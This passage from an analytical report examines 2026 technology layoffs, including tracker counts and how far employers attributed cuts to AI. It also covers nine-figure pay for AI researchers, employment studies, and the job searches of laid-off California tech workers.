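Universities and governments cannot match this pay. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a 2025 study that modeled researchers' careers using nearly seven million papers. It found that the most-cited scholars about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

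The ratio is large partly because the two groups differ in both age and reputation. It also gives no absolute rate. It would hold, for example, if one in 10,000 of the veterans and one in 100 of the young stars left each year. The sharp rise in departures that Sanders and Schneier describe began around the launch of ChatGPT, well before Meta's offers, so nine-figure pay cannot have started it. Such pay may still affect people who will never receive it, by changing what doctoral students expect to earn outside a university.

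The labs attract researchers with chips as well as money. Learning to train a very large model requires many chips, and universities have few, so the labs control access to the experience they pay so much for. Axios noted that the US government also struggled to recruit researchers, even before people with AI skills could hope for tens of millions of dollars elsewhere.

### How many people are in this group

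Packages worth $100 million or more have probably gone to between 10 and 50 people worldwide, though nobody publishes a count. Zuckerberg's memo announcing the new labs listed 11 recruits besides Wang and Friedman, Bosworth spoke of a small number of leadership roles, and reporters have linked only a few named people to nine-figure sums. The upper end of the range allows for secret deals and any packages rivals gave to keep their own people.

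More people could plausibly lead a very large training run. The headhunter put the number in China at 200, and a ByteDance recruiter said the company's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names. If the United States has one to four times as many as China, the total for the two countries is roughly 400 to 1,000.

A much larger group has pay packages worth about $1 million a year or more. OpenAI had around 4,000 employees in 2025. If half of them were researchers and engineers, and the other frontier labs together employed two to six times as many at similar pay, the total would be about 6,000 to 14,000 AI specialists. These multipliers are guesses, and the true number could easily fall outside the range. Even 14,000 would be only about a ninth of the 122,549 tech workers Layoffs.fyi counted as laid off worldwide in 2025. Many more people hold jobs that require some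 AI skill, but for much smaller premiums.

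## The layoffs of 2026 and how far AI caused them

Technology companies announced more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, although American employers as a whole announced far fewer. Challenger counted 178,450 announced technology job cuts from January to November, up 16 percent on the same months of 2025. Its total for all industries was 692,510, down 41 percent, Blumenfeld reports.

The 41 percent drop overstates how much layoffs eased in 2026, because the 2025 total was unusually high. Challenger counted 1,170,821 job cuts in the first eleven months of that year. CME Group attributed 293,753 of them to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. CBS News reported about 21,000 more at companies and nonprofits that lost federal money. Without those cuts, the 2025 total is about 856,000, and the drop to 2026 is 19 percent.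 Retail and warehousing, each down 77 percent, account for most of the remaining drop. In California, employers in all industries announced 137,050 cuts, 21 percent fewer than a year earlier.

Other trackers also show many tech layoffs in 2026. The Layoffs.fyi count had passed its total for all of 2025 by early September, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). Gonzales (2026), in *Tech Layoffs 2026*, gives a higher figure from the job site TrueUp and warns that it includes announced cuts that may not have happened yet. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) cites a third worldwide count, from the research firm TradingPlatforms.

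| Tracker | Tech total for 2026 | Date of the count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 178,450 | End of November | Cuts that US-based software and computer makers announced |
| Layoffs.fyi | 123,305 at 289 companies | Early September | Layoffs worldwide |
| TrueUp | 196,349 | October 23 | People affected at tech companies, in any role |
| TradingPlatforms | 160,377 | Undated, probably summer | Layoffs worldwide, from announcements and WARN notices |

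Tech layoffs were heaviest in the spring. Layoffs.fyi had logged about 92,000 by late April but added only some 31,000 over the next four months. In Challenger's series, technology cuts reached 38,242 in May, the highest monthly total in two years according to *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (James, 2026). Technology also led all industries in announced hiring that month. Its monthly cuts had fallen to 6,949 by November.

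Employers in the wider job market were laying off few workers and hiring few. They cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment still fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits dropped to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Most people with jobs were safe in them, but those who had just lost one were much worse off because so few employers were hiring.

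### The reasons companies gave

| Company | Cuts | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16,000 in January 2026, after 14,000 in October 2025 | Less bureaucracy and fewer layers of management. It denied that AI was the reason |
| Block | More than 4,000 in February, close to half its staff | AI tools let much smaller teams do the work |
| Meta | 8,000 announced in April, about 10 percent of its staff | To offset its spending on AI |
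| Snap | About 1,000 | AI |
| Oracle | 25,754, by TradingPlatforms' count | Restructuring around AI services, in the tracker's description |
| Microsoft | Further cuts in 2026, after 15,000 in 2025 | Gave no specifics, but said it was still hiring in strategic areas |
| Cisco | About 4,000 in May | Investment in AI infrastructure |
| Intuit | 3,000 in May, 17 percent of its staff | Simpler operations, "not about AI" |

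The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some of the most coveted jobs in America aren’t safe anymore* includes the Amazon and Microsoft statements, and TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) includes those of Meta, Cisco and Intuit. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists Block, Snap and the software company Atlassian among the firms that blamed AI for large cuts.

Of these companies, only Block clearly claimed that AI could already do the work of the people it laid off. Meta and Cisco said they needed the money for AI, which would be true even if AI had taken over none of the laid-off employees' tasks.

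Amazon's explanation for its layoffs is the least clear. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned staff that efficiencies from AI would lead to job cuts. When the cuts came, the company said AI was not the reason. TradingPlatforms nevertheless classes 17,094 of Amazon's cuts as linked to AI, the second-largest number on its list, after Oracle's.

Trackers can do this because their definitions are broad. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes any layoff that the company or the press attributes to AI, whether the aim was to pay for AI, replace people with it, or respond to a market that AI had disrupted. Layoffs at a software firm that lost customers to an AI competitor would qualify. TradingPlatforms, which also includes "strategic AI pivots," links 90,065 of its 160,377 layoffs to AI, or 56 percent. In early August, IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year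 to date* (2026) gave 91,215 out of 163,427, also 56 percent. The two sets of figures are so close that they probably come from successive editions of the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Cuts that employers blamed on AI

Challenger counts AI-attributed layoffs, meaning job cuts for which the employer gives AI as a reason, across all industries in the United States. It counted 142,393 from January to November 2026, about 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). In the same months of 2025 it counted 54,694, or just under 5 percent. The number rose by 160 percent, while the share more than quadrupled, partly because the DOGE cuts had dropped out of the total.

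The monthly figures fluctuate. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) gives the figures for spring. Those for August and September are calculated by subtraction, using the total through July in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

| Month of 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
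| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| August and September together | about 7,400 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

More than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts came in March, April and May. The monthly figures mostly reflect when a few large companies announced cuts. If AI were displacing workers as fast as it became able to do their jobs, the figures should rise fairly steadily, since AI systems did not get worse between May and October.

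Procter & Gamble alone very probably accounts for most of the job cuts that companies attributed to AI in November. Andy Challenger said that AI was back "in a big way" that month and that the companies citing it now included consumer-goods makers and insurers, such as Procter & Gamble and Allstate, Inland News Today reports. Procter & Gamble had announced that it would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Challenger does not publish a breakdown by company, but consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Cuts announced in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If Procter & Gamble does account for most of the AI figure, that figure consists largely of factory and logistics jobs that the company expects to eliminate over four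 years, and the automation involved may have little to do with chatbots or coding tools.

Challenger's headline number also doesn't show how many of the AI-attributed cuts were in tech, though Andy Challenger called the sector the "epicenter" in June. We can make a rough estimate by leaving out November, which had an unusual mix of cuts. From January to October, employers blamed AI for 121,401 cuts, and technology companies announced 171,501 cuts for all reasons. If between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the AI-attributed cuts were at technology companies, they make up 47 to 64 percent of the sector's total. Both fractions are guesses, but the resulting range includes TradingPlatforms' figure of 56 percent. So tech employers, or the people who classify their announcements, linked roughly half of the year's tech layoffs to AI.

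Job cuts attributed to AI are a large share of tech layoffs but a tiny share of all layoffs. They averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey shows that American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

### When AI does the work, and when managers expect it to

AI can lead to layoffs in four ways. It can do work that employees used to do. Managers can cut jobs early because they expect AI to do the work soon. A company can move money from payroll to data centers and AI specialists. Or managers can cut jobs for some other reason and give AI as the explanation.

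AI rarely does all of anyone's job, so direct replacement usually works through saved time. If AI tools save each of ten programmers a fifth of their working week, eight people can do what ten did. A company that wants the same amount of software can then lay off two, while one with a long list of unbuilt products may keep all ten and build more. So even an accurate measurement of the time saved isn't enough to work out how many people will lose their jobs, because that also depends on how much more work the company wants done.

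The clearest cases are in customer support, where a company can count the questions that software answers without a person. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work. Block's claim went far beyond a single task. It said, in effect, that a company of any kind could now run with about half the people. The only real test of that is whether Block can operate for a few years without the people it cut.

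A program manager at Microsoft told The Washington Post anonymously, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that leaders were exaggerating what AI could do and that the remaining staff had to take on the extra work. If that is typical, some of the work that AI supposedly took over has gone to other people. This is the view of one employee who feared being laid off next, but staff who have to cover for departed colleagues are in a good position to know whether software is doing the work.

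In CBS News' *Bay Area tech workers feeling the strain amid mounting layoffs*, Michael Bernick, a former head of California's Employment Development Department, named AI taking over some tasks as only one of three causes of the weak job market. The other two were over-hiring during the pandemic and companies investing in AI at the expense of other things, including staff.

Layoffs made in anticipation of AI's effects are easier to document, because executives talk openly about what they expect. Jassy's warning came months before Amazon's cuts. Mark Zuckerberg said early in 2026 that AI would "dramatically change the way that we work" that year, and that Meta would need flatter teams. Some companies' plans extend too far ahead for anyone to have measured the savings yet. The payments company PayPal wants to cut about 20 percent of its workforce, some 4,760 people, over two to three years,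 and Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030.

A company that has seen software do the work has no reason to refill the job, but one that cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work may find that it expected too much and start hiring again. At first, this difference matters little to the person who loses the job. Expectations also let AI affect employment before the technology is ready, and at many companies at once, because executives read the same forecasts and watch their competitors. This fits the cluster of layoff announcements in the spring better than gradual replacement does.

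### Meta's payroll and its data centers

TechSpot's headline put the third explanation bluntly: the industry was cutting jobs "to fund AI." Meta is the natural test because it gave the cost of AI as its reason, and because American companies have to disclose what their median employee earns. Meta's figure for 2024 was about $417,000, including equity. It planned to spend more than $100 billion in 2026 on data centers and related hardware. Then:

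8,000 employees × $417,000 = about $3.3 billion a year

$3.3 billion ÷ $100 billion = 3.3 percent

The saving would pay for about twelve days of the year's capital expenditure. This assumes that the people Meta dismissed earned the median, that median pay had not changed much since 2024, and that Meta saved a full year's pay and hired no replacements. It leaves out benefits, payroll taxes and office space, which would raise the saving, and severance, which would lower it in the first year. Even if each departure saved twice as much, the total would be under 7 percent of the spending. If Meta had dismissed all of its roughly 80,000 employees, at the original estimate of the saving per person, it would have freed $33 billion, a third of its planned capital expenditure.

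So the cuts did not literally fund the data centers. They seem to offset more of the cost in Meta's reported profits, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. If $100 billion of hardware lasts five years, it reduces profit by $20 billion a year, and a saving of $3.3 billion offsets about 17 percent of that. But if Meta spends $100 billion a year for three years, the yearly charge reaches $60 billion, and the same saving offsets less than 6 percent of it. The layoffs may do more to reassure shareholders that managers are watching other costs. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, told The Washington Post that tech companies were under financial pressure from the data-center build-out.

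The same $3.3 billion in savings from Meta's 8,000 layoffs, though too little to pay for its chips, could have paid for every star researcher the company hired and many more. It would cover 53 packages like Matt Deitke's, at $62.5 million a year each, which is probably more than the number of people in the world with nine-figure offers.

There is no evidence that Meta moved the money from one group to the other. A company's money is pooled, and Meta made its most expensive offers almost a year before it announced these layoffs. The sums do show a change in what the company thinks is worth paying for, and AI can lead to layoffs this way without doing any of the workers' jobs. This is also the most reversible of the four. If investors lose patience with AI spending, a company that cut staff to offset the cost of its data centers has less reason to keep cutting for that purpose, though it may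 cut for other reasons.

### The case for AI washing

AI washing is the practice of presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Managers have an obvious motive to do this. Saying that they are reorganizing around AI suggests foresight and pleases investors more than admitting that they hired too many people in 2021. Challenger does not investigate the reasons employers give, so it can't filter out AI washing.

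Several facts fit the accusation. Tech companies were cutting heavily in 2022 and 2023, when hardly any of them mentioned AI. Daniel Keum, who studies labor-market policy at Columbia Business School, thought the cuts of early 2026 probably still came partly from winding down projects started during the pandemic, alongside restructuring around AI. The labels also overlap. In the first eleven months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld, employers blamed "restructuring" for 128,255 cuts and the closing of a store, unit or department for another 178,531. A company that removes a layer of managers and buys AI tools in the same quarter can attribute its cuts to either restructuring or AI, and by 2026 "AI" had become the more fashionable choice. Some of the 160 percent increase may therefore be layoffs that companies would previously have attributed to other causes.

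Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, looked for the mass replacement of workers that some commentators describe. "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data," she told Human Resources Director. She also said that workplace AI projects fail when companies start by asking what they could automate, without a business problem to solve. The article concludes from this that a plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify which work will be redesigned. By that standard, Salesforce's statement about support staff does fairly well, while Pinterest's announcement that it would cut 15 percent of its staff in pursuit of an "AI-forward strategy" does badly.

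Employers also have reasons to play down AI's part in layoffs. A company that says it replaced people with software may attract politicians' attention and frighten its remaining staff, whose cooperation it needs to make the software work. Intuit was adopting AI when it cut 3,000 jobs but insisted that the layoffs were not about AI, and Amazon withdrew an AI explanation that its own chief executive had given. Both companies could easily have blamed AI if it were simply the most flattering excuse. Some employers therefore probably overstate AI's part and others hide it, and nobody knows which group is larger.

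Low unemployment is also weaker evidence for AI washing than it seems. Tech is a small part of the economy, so even a severe slump there hardly moves the national rate. People with months of severance may also be slow to claim benefits (Intuit gave 16 weeks). Over-hiring explains less each year. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 had corrected much of the mistake by the end of 2023, so over-hiring seems unlikely to explain why more tech cuts were announced in 2026 than in 2025.

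AI was most likely a cause of a large share of the 2026 tech layoffs, mostly because companies cut jobs to pay for AI or expected it to take over the work. Work that AI had already taken over probably explains a much smaller share, concentrated in customer support and some programming. Employers or trackers connected half of tech layoffs with AI, which is a reasonable guess at how often AI played any part in the decision but far too high as an estimate of how many people it replaced.

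### What studies of employment add

Economists can check whether employment has fallen more in occupations where AI can do much of the work, without relying on the stated reasons for layoffs. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks were to AI, then tracked employment in each by age, using monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but not among older workers in the same occupations.

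The study also compared workers within the same company, to remove the effect of shocks that hit the whole firm. If a firm loses a big customer and freezes all hiring, for example, the freeze hurts young programmers and young warehouse staff alike, so it can't explain why the programmers do worse. With such shocks removed, the study still found young workers in exposed jobs 13 percent behind. In August 2026 the same three economists put the gap at 19 percent, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

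The 19 percent gap measures young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to a comparison group, not the share who were dismissed. If employment in the comparison group had grown from 100 to 110, a fall from 100 to 89 in the exposed group would produce the same gap. Much of that fall could come from companies not hiring graduates to replace people who left. The finding is strong evidence that something changed for beginners in exposed work, and AI is the main suspected cause. It is much weaker evidence about why Meta laid off a 45-year-old program manager in the spring. If anything, the results for older workers suggest that AI was not yet replacing people like that in large numbers.

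A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to companies hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

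Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the assumed trend. A hypothetical workforce of 40 million would reach 44.4 million after seven years if it grew by 1.5 percent a year, but 42.9 million if it grew by 1 percent, a difference of 1.5 million jobs. So if white-collar growth was going to slow by half a percentage point anyway, a gap as large as the reported one could appear without AI. The actual fall of 700,000 is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a trend. But it began while interest rates were still rising, and too early for AI to explain its first months.

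Research in other countries has found smaller effects, or none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving time, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. The design is careful, though the data end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long programming tasks, and Danish employers had not gone through Silicon Valley's hiring boom. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 article in Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to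 AI, which is a reason to doubt that AI explains the whole American gap.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they appear to, because Humlum and Vestergaard mainly followed people who already had jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little harm to experienced workers. A company can hire fewer beginners without harming its current staff. The Banque de France reported this pattern in October 2026, finding that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible drop in total headcount.

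Layoffs are the part of the story with the least evidence from careful studies. CFi.CN mentions research in which large companies that had adopted AI laid off a relatively high proportion of their staff. This addresses layoffs more directly than a study of hiring does, but big tech companies were early adopters of AI and also some of the heaviest over-hirers of 2021, so the link could exist even if AI caused no layoffs. To separate the effect of AI from that of over-hiring, researchers would need to compare companies that hired equally fast during the pandemic and then adopted AI at different speeds.

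## What laid-off California tech workers found when they looked for work in 2026

Information on how long laid-off California tech workers took to find another job, and what it paid, comes mainly from interviews with job seekers and recruiters and from state employment figures. Layoff counts don't include it. The people interviewed described a job market in decline, but the state's unemployment rate fell during 2026.

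### Four people in the Los Angeles Times

The May 2026 article *AI, layoffs and the worsening job market for California tech workers* reported that the job market was getting worse for tech workers, who had hoped for a rebound. Its main example was Basem Istanbouli, 33, an account manager whom Google had laid off more than a year before. He called his job search "brutal." He got plenty of interviews and often reached the final round, but he had not received an offer in the Bay Area.

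In December 2025, Istanbouli also founded (un)PTO, a hiking group for people between jobs, whose name plays on the abbreviation for paid time off. Some of its weekly hikes drew more than 90 people, according to The Independent's *Hikes, gambling, and moving to India* (2026). By May the group had about 600 members. They trade job tips and introductions, and those who find work can refer the others. Istanbouli had concluded that applying was not enough and candidates needed contacts who could get a hiring manager to notice them.

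Kira Martins, 36, who lives in Los Angeles, managed digital assets at Snap until the company laid her off in April. She had savings and a trip to India planned, and she did not intend to apply widely until later in the year. Jason Zhang, 25, joined Google as a software engineer in 2022 and lost the job in 2026. His video about it went viral and he gained more than 54,000 Instagram followers, but he wanted another engineering job and expected to spend months preparing for interviews. Bruce Bowers, 64, who had worked in tech for more than 40 years, retired after Oracle let him go from his job as a product manager.

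Robert Lucido of Magnit, a California company that manages contractors for tech giants, said in the article that candidates faced several rounds of interviews, that employers could take up to six months to fill a full-time job, and that the salaries they offered had been dropping. Recruiters said companies were also merging roles, interviewing more people for each one, and requiring AI skills. Paul Flaharty of the staffing firm Robert Half said companies were cutting some jobs but also creating others tied to AI, and he urged laid-off workers to train for the new ones.

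Of the four laid-off workers, only Istanbouli had searched for a long time without success. Martins had barely started, Zhang was still preparing, and Bowers wasn't looking. The article is therefore better evidence of how different people react to a layoff than of how often they fail to find work.

A hike for the unemployed also attracts a disproportionate share of people with long searches. Suppose companies lay off 100 people every month, of whom 90 find work in two months and ten take twenty months. At any moment, 180 people with short searches (90 × 2) and 200 with long ones (10 × 20) are looking for work. A reporter who met a random group of them would find more than half in the middle of a twenty-month search, although only a tenth of laid-off workers have one.

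We can learn from a few interviews what a job search involves and where it goes wrong, but not how common Istanbouli's experience is. Recruiters see many more searches than any one candidate does, although Magnit and Robert Half both make money from contract work, which many people take when they can't find a permanent job.

### From the application to the offer

Many applicants don't get interviews. Frank Uribe-Medina, 24, learned after Christmas that his employer was moving jobs from the Los Angeles area to Virginia. By mid-February he had applied for nearly 150 openings without getting an interview, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Juan Ruiz, who has AI skills and more than ten years of management experience in tech, had sent out hundreds of applications since October 2024. "Nobody's calling back," he said in a CNN article by Mena, *AI is booming on the West Coast*. Ruiz was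 trying to move to a better-paid job, so the unemployed are also competing with people like him.

The clearest comparison with earlier years comes from Seattle, where Derek Tellin, a systems administrator, told Nickelsburg (2026), in *From coder to shuttle driver*, that he had applied for 180 jobs in three months and had one interview. When he lost a job in 2018, he was out of work for about four months but "had interviews all the time." He is only one person, but he was searching in the same field both times. If one in five interviews led to an offer (an invented and fairly generous figure), he would need 900 applications, or about fifteen months, to get an offer at his 2026 rate.

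Laid-off tech workers had trouble finding work partly because California had too few openings for the number of people looking. In early 2026 the state had 1.9 unemployed people for every job opening, compared with 1.1 in the country as a whole, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan think tank. Employers that combine two jobs into one make this worse, because they remove an opening and may also reject anyone who has done only one of the two jobs.

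Candidates who pass the first screening face more interviews than they used to. A senior engineering manager in Silicon Valley, laid off in October 2025, told The Independent that he had gone through more than 50 rounds at companies including Meta, LinkedIn and Amazon, with several near misses. AI systems conduct some interviews. Jessica Bryant, a software engineer in Virginia, had one of these and suspected, without proof, that the company mainly wanted to improve the system.

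Repeated failure in the final round, as in Istanbouli's case, is less of a judgment on the candidate than it feels. Suppose a company brings two equally good people to the final round. The chance of losing ten such finals in a row is about one in a thousand. With four finalists it is:

0.75¹⁰ = 0.056, or about 6 percent

When employers double the shortlist, some good candidates will be rejected ten times through bad luck alone. Employers lose little by interviewing more people, since a good candidate in a crowded market will probably still be available next month.

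The experiences of the few people in these articles also suggest that it matters where someone worked before. Istanbouli, who had worked at Google, got interviews but was rejected in the final round, while Uribe-Medina, who taught himself to program and then put himself through a degree, got no interviews. This fits research showing that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs exposed to AI but not among their experienced colleagues, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

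Laid-off workers who do get an offer may find it pays less than their old job. PPIC found that average pay in the San Francisco metropolitan area, after inflation, was 7.8 percent lower than before the pandemic, while the average for private-sector workers across the state had risen 1.8 percent since January 2019. This is the best regional figure available, though it is only loosely related to tech. The regional drop fits Lucido's account of falling offers, but an average also falls when well-paid jobs disappear, even if no remaining worker takes a pay cut.

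### Pay cuts, contract work and leaving tech

The engineering manager eventually took a job at a start-up for less than a third of his former pay, probably with longer hours. He saw it partly as a chance to work close to the cutting edge of AI. He didn't give details such as how much of his pay at each company was equity, so it's unclear how much worse off he is.

Jonathan Denno found work faster. Fidelity Information Services laid him off in January 2026, after he had worked there as a software test analyst for more than a decade. He spent less than half his working time on applications and the rest on training, and by mid-May he had a contract job at Apple. The Independent credits the training, which may well have helped, but there is no way to know whether Apple would have hired him without it.

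Contract jobs seem to be the most common compromise in these accounts. Megan Slabinski of Robert Half told Nickelsburg that more people who had always had permanent jobs were considering them because companies were shifting positions to contracts. She said companies were doing so because AI work changes so fast that they may not need the same skills in a year or two. For the worker, a contract usually means no equity and a new search when it ends. Elbert Nguyen, a 25-year-old engineering technician in Oakland, lost a contract job at the chipmaker AMD in April and got no severance. He was still confident he would find another within two months because so many companies were using contractors to save money.

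Other people left tech altogether. Andy Challenger said laid-off tech workers were increasingly turning to finance and health care. *In the wake of layoffs, some tech workers are exploring new careers* (Nickelsburg, 2026) describes some taking lower-paid temporary jobs and others making what NPR called radical career changes. Daniel DePaolo, a software engineer in Seattle for 20 years, lost two jobs in quick succession and quit a third because of burnout. After searching for about seven months, he took a job driving a private shuttle for Microsoft employees.

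Joseph Tinner, 59, was considering something similar in the Bay Area. He had moved easily from Verizon to Fitbit to Workday, where he taught customers to use the company's products. Workday laid him off in early 2025, and a year and hundreds of applications later he had no job, according to a March 2026 Los Angeles Times article by Wong, *Hundreds of applications, no jobs and AI replacements*. He had tried pouring beer for fun and was thinking about doing more artwork. He had more years to fund than Bowers, who was five years older and could treat his layoff as the start of retirement.

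Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti gave Wong a reason unrelated to AI. Companies hire less as they grow and their products mature. If several of the Bay Area's largest employers have reached that stage at the same time, a worker laid off by one can't count on the others to be adding staff.

The Los Angeles Times also mentions people who went back to study or founded start-ups, but it doesn't profile any. Nobody seems to have counted how many people take each route. This makes official figures harder to interpret, because nearly all the routes take a person out of the unemployment rate. Suppose that of 100 laid-off engineers, 40 find new tech jobs, 15 take other work, 10 retire, 5 become full-time students, 5 leave the country and 25 keep looking. Official surveys would count only those 25 as unemployed, although 60 of the 100 no longer work in tech.

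### The 60-day limit for visa holders

Many foreign engineers in Silicon Valley work on an H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer that sponsors them. If the job ends, federal rules let them stay for up to 60 days, or until their authorized stay runs out if that comes sooner. A new employer has to offer them a job and file a petition to sponsor them before that period ends. Otherwise, they have to apply for a different immigration status or leave the country.

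The 60 days normally start after the last day for which the worker receives wages. Workers who get 60 days' notice of a mass layoff and stay on the payroll throughout it have about 120 days in all. Severance pay doesn't extend the period. Even 120 days is too short to wait for an employer that takes six months to fill a job, as Lucido said some do. A visa holder has a strong reason to take the first acceptable offer, and employers who know this have less reason to offer more.

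Some people plan to leave even without such a deadline. The engineering manager, who was in his late thirties, worried that his skills were becoming outdated every six months. He wanted to move his family back to India in 2027, where he expected living costs to be at most a third of those in California and where his savings could last until retirement. *For Indians, Silicon Valley's lure is fading with AI layoffs* (Bhattacharya, June 2026) described other Indian tech workers who were looking to go home, and linked this to tougher immigration enforcement as well as layoffs.

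### Was the market getting worse?

The Los Angeles Times supported its claim with the Public Policy Institute of California's estimate that information jobs fell 17 percent between mid-2022, near the top of the hiring boom, and February 2026, three months before the article appeared. A drop measured over that whole period doesn't show that 2026 was worse than 2025. The information category also includes Hollywood and leaves out tech workers at companies that make chips or computers.

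The article's next figure, a 0.4 percent decline in Bay Area jobs, covers all jobs in the region since 2022, according to PPIC's report. Readers could easily assume it covers only information jobs, because it directly follows the figure for that industry. The decline is a poor result, since the Bay Area was the only part of California with a net loss and had grown 7.5 percent over a similar period before the pandemic. But gains in other industries nearly offset the losses in tech and elsewhere, leaving the region's economy stalled.

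The state's monthly figures cover the months before and after the article. The December numbers come from California EDD's *Employers Shed 1,700 Jobs*, and most of the others come from California EDD's *News and Announcements*. The October increase is calculated from the state's share of national job growth, as reported in Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026).

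| Month | California unemployment rate | Change in payroll jobs, all industries |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5.5% | −1,700 |
| March 2026 | 5.3% | +37,500 |
| April | 5.3% | 0 |
| May | 5.3% | −15,600 |
| June | 5.2% | +6,100 |
| July | 5.1% | −20,500 |
| August | 5.1% | +23,100 |
| September | 5.1% | −9,300 |
| October | 5.0% | about +47,000 |

The figures for December, July, September and October are first estimates, which the state usually revises. The rate fell by half a percentage point in ten months, though it stayed the same in April, May, August and September. Newsom's office was therefore wrong to say it had fallen for 11 months in a row, and Mena was wrong to report in August that it had climbed steadily since the start of the year.

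Job growth was much less steady than the fall in unemployment. On these estimates, California lost about 16,000 jobs from May to September, so employment was close to flat in the five months after the article's figures end. Over the full year to September, however, jobs grew 0.72 percent in California and 0.31 percent nationally, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *Vital signs* (2026).

Unemployment can fall without much hiring when people stop looking for work, as Bowers did. The Legislative Analyst's Office wrote, apparently in spring 2026, that the rate had held at 5.3 percent only because people who leave the labor force aren't counted as unemployed. The improvement in the first half of the year is therefore less encouraging than it looks, though the October gain in jobs did come from hiring.

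Much of that hiring was in industries where a software engineer's experience is of little use. Private education and health services added 15,200 jobs in October, while the information industry added 1,900. Tech jobs were still falling in April, according to California EDD's *California Unemployment Holds at 5.3 Percent as Tech Jobs Keep Sliding* (2026). Mena reported that information employment hit a six-year low that month and was only slightly higher by June.

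The article was right that things were getting worse in tech when it appeared, because the information industry was still losing jobs that spring. By autumn the industry seems to have stopped shrinking, without regaining many of the jobs it had lost. For job seekers in general, "getting worse" is too strong. In a separate review of 2025, PPIC found that the number of unemployed people per opening was the highest since the mid-2010s, apart from the worst of the pandemic, but had hardly changed in two years. Someone who had been searching all that time could still reasonably feel that things were getting worse, because their savings were running down and the gap on their résumé was growing.

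*Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) found no statewide link between an occupation's exposure to AI and the number of unemployment claims from it. But claims were above pre-pandemic levels among some groups of tech-related workers in exposed occupations. Ben Hyman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Mena that claims were rising especially among people in the Bay Area with advanced degrees. According to the paper, these patterns are only descriptive, and over-hiring in the same occupations could also produce them.

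Local unemployment rates barely reflect any of this. San Mateo County, where Meta has its headquarters, had California's lowest rate in October, at 3.6 percent (Velie, 2026, *San Luis Obispo County unemployment rate continues falling*). The comparable state rate was 4.9 percent, which differs from the 5.0 percent above because county figures are not seasonally adjusted. The county rate covers only residents. Many people who worked at Meta's campus live elsewhere, and a former employee who can no longer afford the county and moves away is no longer counted in its rate.

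### Layoff notices in Silicon Valley and San Francisco

Layoffs near the big tech campuses increased in 2026. *Tech layoffs in 2026 already nearing 2025 total* (Bensen, 2026) reports that Joint Venture Silicon Valley, a regional research group, counted 7,295 tech layoffs in the first half of the year, only 9 percent fewer than in all of 2025. That implies about 8,000 layoffs in 2025. The pace in the first half of 2026 was about the same as in 2023, a very bad year in which the group counted 14,501. A local leader nevertheless described Silicon Valley as in a "boom."

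Meta alone cut more than 3,300 jobs in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties in 2026. If all of these cuts came in the first half, they make up 45 percent of the first-half total. One company's layoffs can therefore turn an ordinary year into a terrible one in these figures, so a rise this large doesn't mean that most local tech companies were cutting more.

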